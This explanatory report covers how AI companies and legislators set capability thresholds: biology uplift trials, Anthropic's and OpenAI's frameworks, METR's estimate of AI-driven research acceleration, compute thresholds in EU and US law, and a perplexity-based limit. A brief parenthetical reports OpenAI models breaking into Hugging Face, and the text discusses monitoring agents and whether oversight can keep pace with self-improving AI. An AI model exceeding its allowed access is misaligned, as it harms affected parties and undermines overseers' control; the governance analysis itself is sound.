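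A larger trial has since tested part of the step from work on paper to work in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published by the research organisation Active Site in February 2026, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on laboratory tasks that resemble those needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had just the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Pooling the tasks gave an uplift of about 1.4, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 would mean that AI made people perform worse.

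The two trials used different tasks and people, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the laboratory result suggests that a plan-writing test can exaggerate practical danger. The laboratory trial is the better indicator, but it is slow. It took place in the summer of 2025, and by the time the results came out, developers had replaced the models the participants used.

### "We cannot rule it out"

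Anthropic released Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, with filters against questions about weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, but could no longer clearly rule it out. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* of the time allowed weaker safeguards only for a model "sufficiently far away" from the threshold, so Anthropic had to use the stronger ones while it was uncertain.

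Two months later, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology. It described the rating as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Under these decisions, a threshold applies when the company can't rule out that a model has the ability, rather than only when it concludes that the model does. This will produce more false alarms and fewer misses, which is reasonable when a false alarm means some blocked biology questions and a miss could mean an epidemic. It also gives the company a reason to improve its tests, because with poor ones it will have to add safeguards earlier than necessary.

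OpenAI used the same approach for a more serious level in August 2026. A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached this level. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training.

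On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* declared Astra the first model to meet the Critical threshold. As a precaution, OpenAI had therefore put controls in place more than three weeks before it was sure it needed them. It then released the model with stronger safeguards. The framework OpenAI published in 2025 had shown outsiders roughly where the Critical threshold was, but it had not specified what the company would do about a model that met it, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time.

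### Why automated AI research is the hardest case

AI research requires programming, mathematics, planning and good judgement about which experiments to run. A system that could do all of this would be close to what many people mean by AGI. Companies have a threshold for automated AI research because such a system could develop every other dangerous ability much sooner than anyone had planned.

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds at the time, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It admitted that ruling this out had become difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Part of the evidence in its risk report that month was a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the survey provided little evidence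 for this because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

Anthropic's current policy no longer includes the entry-level threshold. The remaining threshold is met if AI can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. To count as a dramatic acceleration, AI capabilities must be improving at twice the fastest rate that Anthropic has seen over at least three model generations without much help from AI, and automated research must plausibly be a substantial part of the reason.

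Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year, developers train their models with 3 times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods make each unit of computing 3 times as effective. Models then improve as if they had 3 × 3 = 9 times as much computing. Over two normal years, the gain is 9 × 9 = 81-fold, so the rate has doubled if developers achieve that gain in one year.

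If computing power still grows only threefold, better methods must supply the other factor of 27. That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years' worth of better methods in one year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes on to ask how much faster researchers would have to work. They also need computing power for experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally:

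speed of improvement in methods ∝ √(research labour × computing for experiments)

Tripling the speed without extra computing power for experiments therefore requires 3² = 9 times as much research labour. Cotra allows for a range of 4 to 9, and thinks the figure may now be about 10, because researchers find the easiest improvements first.

In April 2026, Anthropic clarified what its policy means by doubling "the rate of progress". Readers had noticed that the phrase could mean doubling researchers' productivity. In Cotra's simple model, that would make methods improve √2 (about 1.4) times as fast but overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, because computing power would grow at the same rate as before. Anthropic chose the stricter reading, that progress itself must double, which a model is much less likely to meet. It said that the substance of the policy hadn't significantly changed.

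### Several measures of the same speed-up

People who ask how much AI speeds up AI research have come up with very different answers:

| What somebody measured or estimated | Result |
|---|---|
| Code that Anthropic's staff merged per day, spring 2026 against 2021–24 | 8 times |
| Speed of work, as people reported it to METR | 3 times |
| Value of work, as people reported it to METR | 1.4 to 2 times |
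| Informal estimates by Anthropic's staff, using internal models | About 12 times |
| Anthropic's progress on benchmarks | 1.9 times |

Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, since programming is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), who led METR's original study of time horizons, still calculates that researchers' output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. If Kwa is right and Anthropic had chosen the looser reading of "double", it might have crossed its threshold by the summer.

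Self-reports are easier to collect but harder to interpret. In its survey, METR (2026) expected speed to overstate value, because people may use AI to do quickly what they wouldn't otherwise have bothered to do. Anthropic had also published a figure showing a fourfold increase in productivity from its Mythos model. On one reading, the company would find AI as useful as having all its technical staff do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, thought that very unlikely.

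In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regularly publishing figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents and intervene in what they do, and how the company divides its computing power. Such figures could reveal acceleration before it appears in finished models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated the share of research done by AI and concluded that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027. But AI could do a large share of the work without making progress much faster, if the remaining human work or the supply of computing power is a bottleneck.

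### What METR found inside Anthropic

Researchers from METR spent eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026, examining Anthropic's data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. The researchers saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves.

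The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

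*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a program or a model can grade. METR also found no bottleneck likely to stop the acceleration.

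Readers can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers had found most informative. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to take METR's word for much of the case, including its reasons for thinking that AI is the main cause. Public data alone would be a poor substitute because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump.

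### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a best estimate just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from data in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

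A difference of 0.03 is far too small to matter given the uncertainty in these estimates. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and that the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

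In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved in the assessment, read the results and concluded that Anthropic had already met it. It isn't possible to tell from the measurements whether it has, because the likely range for the speed-up runs from well below 2 to well above it.

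How Anthropic handles uncertainty therefore matters more than the number. For biology in 2025, it applied stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule the danger out. For AI research, the threshold counts as met under the policy only if the company determines that it has been, so doubt alone no longer triggers the safeguards. Other requirements also depend on this determination. For example, if a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic's public risk report on it omits important information, the company must let an outside reviewer see an almost complete version.

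### Who marks the companies' work?

All three companies write their own thresholds, run or commission the tests, and decide what the results mean. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final judgement on a risk report, and the board approves changes to the policy. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the latest revision, calls it an improvement overall but finds that it still relies on internal judgement, with little external accountability.

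Critics can also point to the timing of some changes. Anthropic removed its entry-level threshold for AI research in the same month that it admitted it was struggling to rule out that its models had reached it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its framework by 18 August, eleven days after it announced that Astra might be Critical. (Other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.) The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the framework in July, although the company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

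Anthropic replies that its policy was always meant to be a "living document". It has published nine versions since 2023, five of them in 2026, with a public record of the changes. New measures need revision, as the history of the thermometer shows, and a company that kept to its first guesses about dangerous AI would be following rules it knew to be wrong. The removal of the entry-level threshold may also have an innocent explanation, because Anthropic had already promised reports on the risk of sabotage for all its much stronger models, which was the main duty that crossing the threshold would have created.

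The reply justifies changing the tests better than it justifies changing what the company must do. An AI company can save money and time if its model falls below the threshold, so a change is easier to trust if the company makes it before knowing how its next model will perform, or if the change makes the rule harder to escape. Fixing the comparison at 2023 made Anthropic's rule harder to escape, but dropping the promise to pause did not, even if Anthropic is right that pausing alone would achieve little.

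## Why do laws count computing power, and what does the count miss?

Most legislators who have set a threshold for AI models have based it on *training compute* rather than on the companies' tests. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, called floating-point operations or FLOP, that it takes to train a model.

A developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it begins, because the number depends mainly on the size of the model and the amount of training data. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that a compute threshold can therefore trigger an audit before training starts. A capability test can't be run that early because there is no model to test yet. Counting operations also doesn't require a theory of intelligence, so two engineers who disagree about whether a model can reason should still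 agree on roughly how many operations went into it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends the count on similar grounds, as an objective but indirect proxy for risk.

Large training runs are also hard to hide. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American laws, would take 10,000 chips 16 weeks and use about as much electricity as 10,000 American homes. But regulators still have to rely on the developer for the exact figure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that none of the regimes it reviews has an independent technical way to check it.

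### How to count the operations

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and it stores what it has learned in adjustable numbers called *parameters*. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by some value and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. The usual rule of thumb is therefore:

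training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This matches the figure Meta reported, which *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) lists alongside those for other models.

For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should include only the parameters used, because the laws count operations and an unused parameter doesn't need any. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, an 18-fold overestimate.

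### What happens at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶?

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks and to report serious incidents. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has them.

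A developer can rebut this presumption. It has two weeks to notify the European Commission after its model reaches the threshold or it learns that the model will. In the notification, it can argue that the model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument and designates the model, the developer can ask for a reassessment after six months.

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute. Annex XIII of the Act lists what it should consider:

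- the number of parameters, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks, and how autonomous and adaptable the model is
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it
- the number of registered end users

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has no such procedure. Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier model", whatever its capabilities. Its developer must publish a report on the model when releasing it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

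The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute, with penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. Legislators amended the act in 2026 to resemble California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
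|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Over 10²⁵ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ |
| Revenue test for the fullest duties | None | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

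Illinois has since passed a law based on the other two states' and was the first to require outside audits, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026). The American figure of 10²⁶ comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which made developers report training runs above that size. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It had set a much lower threshold of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, evidently because its drafters thought the same amount of computing could be more dangerous in one field than in another.

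### A better model for a tenth of the compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train models more efficiently. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had been halving about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. It also estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train. At the eight-month rate, an equally good model would have needed only about 9 × 10²³ three years later, less than a tenth of the EU threshold.

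Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 came out five months apart in 2024. Llama used more than 11 times as much compute, but DeepSeek's technical report has its own model ahead on most tests:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.8% | 90.2% |
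| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 24.5% | 42.0% |

DeepSeek ran these comparisons itself, and SWE-bench Verified has the flaws that OpenAI later found. But the differences in mathematics and programming are too large to be due to chance. The EU presumption applies to Llama and not to DeepSeek-V3, so if either model's abilities in those subjects posed a systemic risk, the presumption covers the wrong model.

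The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations has a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which would put it below the threshold. It also concluded that GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released earlier the same year. These are outsiders' estimates, because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures.

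### Should the number go up or down?

Efficiency gains are an argument for lowering, over time, a threshold meant to catch a fixed danger. If a model that could help a novice grow a pathogen takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, another developer may need only 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

If the target is the most advanced models, as it is in the EU's definition, the argument is for raising the threshold over time instead. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the compute behind leading models has doubled about every six months. A threshold that only the leading models could reach in 2023 will catch many ordinary models a few years later. According to the draft treaty, there were already between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ in mid-2025.

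*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the European Commission can change the EU figure without a new law. California's legislators, by contrast, removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). They also removed models below the compute threshold from the law's coverage.

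The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would let a federal official raise the threshold but not lower it. This is odd because the bill targets a fixed amount of harm (50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage). Raising the threshold would exempt companies that have fallen behind the leaders, but some of them might by then be able to train a model as dangerous as the ones that originally worried Congress. The best defence of the rule is that society may have adapted to those dangers by then, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

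### Ability that barely registers

Developers also improve a model after its main training. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems and is rewarded for good answers. DeepSeek used this method to turn V3 into a reasoning model, R1, which raised the score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 39 to 80 per cent. DeepSeek put the computing cost of this step at $294,000, compared with $5.6 million for V3. California's law counts reinforcement learning along with the original training, but if cost is a fair guide, the step that roughly doubled the model's score added only about 5 per cent to the total. Developers have since put much more computing into this stage, so it now adds more to the count.

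*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples prepared largely with R1. The small model then scored 55.5 per cent on the same contest, well above V3. It scored lower than V3 on graduate-level science, 49 per cent against 59, so it was not better overall. Still, a regulator worried about one skill could overlook a small model that had learned it from a large one, because a count of the computing power used to train the small model leaves out what was used to train the large one.

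New York's legislators noticed this, and the version of the RAISE Act they first passed also covered models that took more than $5 million of computing to distill from a frontier model. That version would still have missed DeepSeek's small model, which must have cost far less to fine-tune.

Computing done when a model is used, called *inference*, can also increase its ability. If a model solves a problem 10 per cent of the time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 per cent. This helps if a program can recognise the correct answer, but many tasks have no such program. Real attempts are also not fully independent, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ operations do what would otherwise take 10²⁶ operations. It also finds that neither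 the EU's rule nor the 2023 US order attached any duty to inference.

Legislators couldn't easily add inference to the count, because it happens after release and each user decides how much to pay for. The developer would have to predict, before training, how much computing power its customers will use for the model's reasoning.

### How good does a first filter have to be?

People who defend compute thresholds mostly accept these objections. AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that training compute should be an initial filter for models that deserve scrutiny, but should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a hard ban on training above 10²⁴ operations, though its drafters would prefer to limit what models can do.

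This defence is good when crossing the threshold only leads to an examination. The EU's system is fairly close to that, because a developer can contest the presumption and the Commission can also examine models below the threshold. California requires little more than documents and incident reports, so a false alarm there means some paperwork for the company.

But a threshold that is only a filter should be low enough to miss very few models that need examining, since nobody will examine a model below it. The estimate for GPT-5 suggests that 10²⁶ was too high for this purpose in 2025, even if newer models have passed it.

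Experts also disagree widely about where the line should be. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them would ban training above a set amount of compute, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷, a thousandfold difference. The drafters who chose 10²⁴ say they set it slightly below what DeepSeek-V3 had used because models of that size already existed and appeared safe. They would monitor runs above 10²² because models trained at that scale had so far seemed innocuous.

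A low threshold is harder on small companies. In October 2026, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked a draft bill from Anthropic that would class models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He has a point that it would cover more companies over time. At the price DeepSeek gave for V3, a run of 10²⁵ operations would cost about $17 million, which a well-funded start-up can already afford. That supports exempting small companies in some other way as much as it supports raising the threshold.

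Any threshold also gives companies a reason to stay just under it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports this worry about both of California's thresholds, compute and revenue. A developer planning to use 1.01 × 10²⁶ operations could cut the run by 1 or 2 per cent with little effect on the model. One planning to use ten times as much would have to give up most of its computing to avoid the rule, which would probably hurt a frontier company more than complying.

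### Regulating the developer instead of the model

*Beyond FLOPs* (2026) warns that more efficient training may undermine compute thresholds and lists other ways to sort models, including benchmark scores, revenue and numbers of users. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) goes further and proposes applying the law to companies rather than to particular models. The trigger might be a company's annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute.

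This would deal with several of the problems above. If DeepSeek spent enough to qualify, V3, R1 and the small distilled model would all be covered, and so would the company's internal use of its models. Accountants already know how to audit spending, and finding a more efficient method doesn't reduce what a company has already spent. But a company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous one model is. A small group that fine-tuned somebody else's open model for cyberattacks might never spend enough to qualify.

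California's revenue test is a limited step in this direction. According to an earlier analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators added it to avoid over-burdening small start-ups. They later raised it from $100 million to $500 million. Revenue is a poor substitute for spending, though. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that a revenue test can miss a lab that has raised a lot of money but sells nothing. Anthropic's 2025 proposal for a transparency law, the *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, would have combined thresholds for compute, compute cost, test results, revenue and research spending.

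### The triggers in Congress

The FRONTIER Act uses three tiers. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out the version introduced in July:

| Tier | Trigger | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model and on serious safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in 36 months | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit |
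| Very large | Also has revenue over $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body to assess its safety continuously |

A lab that had $60 million in revenue and had spent $2 billion would be in the middle tier but would not face California's fullest duties. A lab with no revenue would avoid both, however much it spent. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts the number of top-tier companies at about five.

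The bill's strongest power is the power to suspend a frontier model. The Secretary of Commerce could use it whatever the company's tier, but only after finding that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Compute would determine which developers the Secretary has power over, but officials would still need evidence about the model itself to suspend it.

Two newer proposals would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a licensing system that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make models meet federal safety standards. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the act would cover "frontier models" but gives no number.

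The trigger matters more in these two bills than in California's SB 53. A developer that misjudges whether it meets the trigger might publish a document late under SB 53, but it might release a model illegally under a licensing system.

The Trump administration has tried a trigger based on ability. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of models before release, and it uses classified benchmarks to define which models are covered, according to ML Strategies, a lobbying firm. Such tests might track danger better than a count of operations, and secrecy makes it harder for companies to train for them. But a developer can't use a classified test to check whether its model is covered. In August, five Democratic senators complained of opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*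 (Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what goes into developing them. A limit on capability growth would be hard for CAISI to enforce, given how widely METR's estimates of Anthropic's recent speed-up varied. A limit on compute would be much easier to check. But if efficiency kept improving at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a developer using the same amount of compute could still get nearly three times as much out of it each year.

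## Could a model's prediction error serve as a shared limit?

A fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models over time, as developers learn to train more efficiently. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting the result of training instead, measured by how well the model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), he argued that AI companies should adopt this as a common measure, and he published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

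### How to score a guess

Developers train a language model in stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous amount of text from the tokens before it. Reinforcement learning and other training come later.

*Pretraining loss* is the model's average error in predicting text that it did not see in training. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. You look up the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the negative natural logarithm of each, and average the results. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average:

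loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a text begins "The bank will" and continues "lend you money", with one token per word, and a model gives "lend" a probability of 0.25, "you" 0.5 and "money" 0.8. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.39, 0.69 and 0.22. The loss is their average, 0.77, and the perplexity is about 2.15. The model's average uncertainty is therefore about the same as in a choice between two equally likely words.

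A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Loss rises sharply when the model gives a low probability to the word that actually appears. If it had given "money" a probability of only 0.01, its loss would have been 2.23.

### Why does better prediction go with broader ability?

Text includes worked sums, computer programs and records of chess games. Being able to add helps in predicting the last digit of a sum, and knowing what a program is for helps in predicting its next line. A model that gets better at predicting all kinds of text therefore tends to pick up many abilities that nobody taught it separately.

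Pachocki puts this in terms of compression. A program that predicts text well can store it in less space by giving the most likely tokens the shortest codes. In his view, most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor.

Prediction error is an inexact measure of ability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one, because perplexity also rewards confidence. For example, two models might each choose between two words ten times. The first gives the right word a probability of 60 per cent on nine occasions and 40 per cent on the tenth. The second gives it 90 per cent on eight occasions and 45 per cent on the other two. The first model favours the right word more often, but the second has the lower average loss (0.24, against 0.55) and therefore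 the lower perplexity.

### OpenAI's curve and the proposed limits

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5. It measured them on a fixed set of its own internal code, which it keeps out of training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists what Pachocki says arrived at each level:

| Loss | Model | New abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
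| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Recent models | Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | A newer model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | None yet | Unknown, but Pachocki expects them to be transformative |

The scale is logarithmic, so these differences are larger than they look. At an error of 0.99, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the right tokens is 37 per cent. It rises to 47 per cent at 0.76 and would reach 50 per cent at 0.69.

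Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Companies would then move on to the next limit. He sees this as urgent because, soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematics problems appeared one after another in a single internal chat thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that work on monitoring could keep up.

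A model might reach the first limit soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In November, OpenAI had an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the new pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old pace.

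Pachocki admits that he can't say which abilities will appear at 0.68 to 0.70, and that perhaps nobody is testing for them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale. This uncertainty is a serious problem for anyone choosing a cut-off, but it also supports having some limit, since a company that can't predict what its next model will do has good reason to stop and examine it.

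Equal drops in loss may not be equal improvements, either. Some of any text is impossible to predict, such as a name a programmer chose on a whim, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows what it is. Going from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only about a sixth if it is 0.30.

### How much smarter than people?

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with an essay on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want companies to agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, to raise that limit in steps, and to show before each step that their safeguards are good enough. They suggest using Pachocki's measure for the limit. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that the essay names no outside body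 to verify compliance. Neither outlet reports a number for any step.

Perplexity is a strange unit for that purpose because OpenAI's scale has no human level marked on it. Measuring one would not help, because language models passed that level years ago. Researchers at Redwood Research found in 2022 that people are worse at guessing the next token than even small language models, which could do very little useful work.

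### One cut-off, four models

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's losses in return and agreed that AI must not be left to improve itself without human oversight. He calls loss an excellent research tool, which can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心, in a detailed Chinese account of the exchange, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), adds that loss sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins.

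Kaplan's first objection is that loss misses whatever a model gains after pretraining. He compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Suppose companies had wanted to hold back any model that scored above 140, and had set a limit at a loss of 0.89. They would have held back GPT-4.5, which did not score above 140, and released o1 and o3, which did. A limit of 0.91 would have held back all four models, including GPT-4o, the weakest. No limit on loss could have separated the two strongest models from the other two.

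This is because OpenAI had changed its methods. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how developers began to apply a great deal of reinforcement learning to existing pretrained models, which produced o1 and o3. Anthropic did much the same. Three versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, have the same loss of 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 140.5. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

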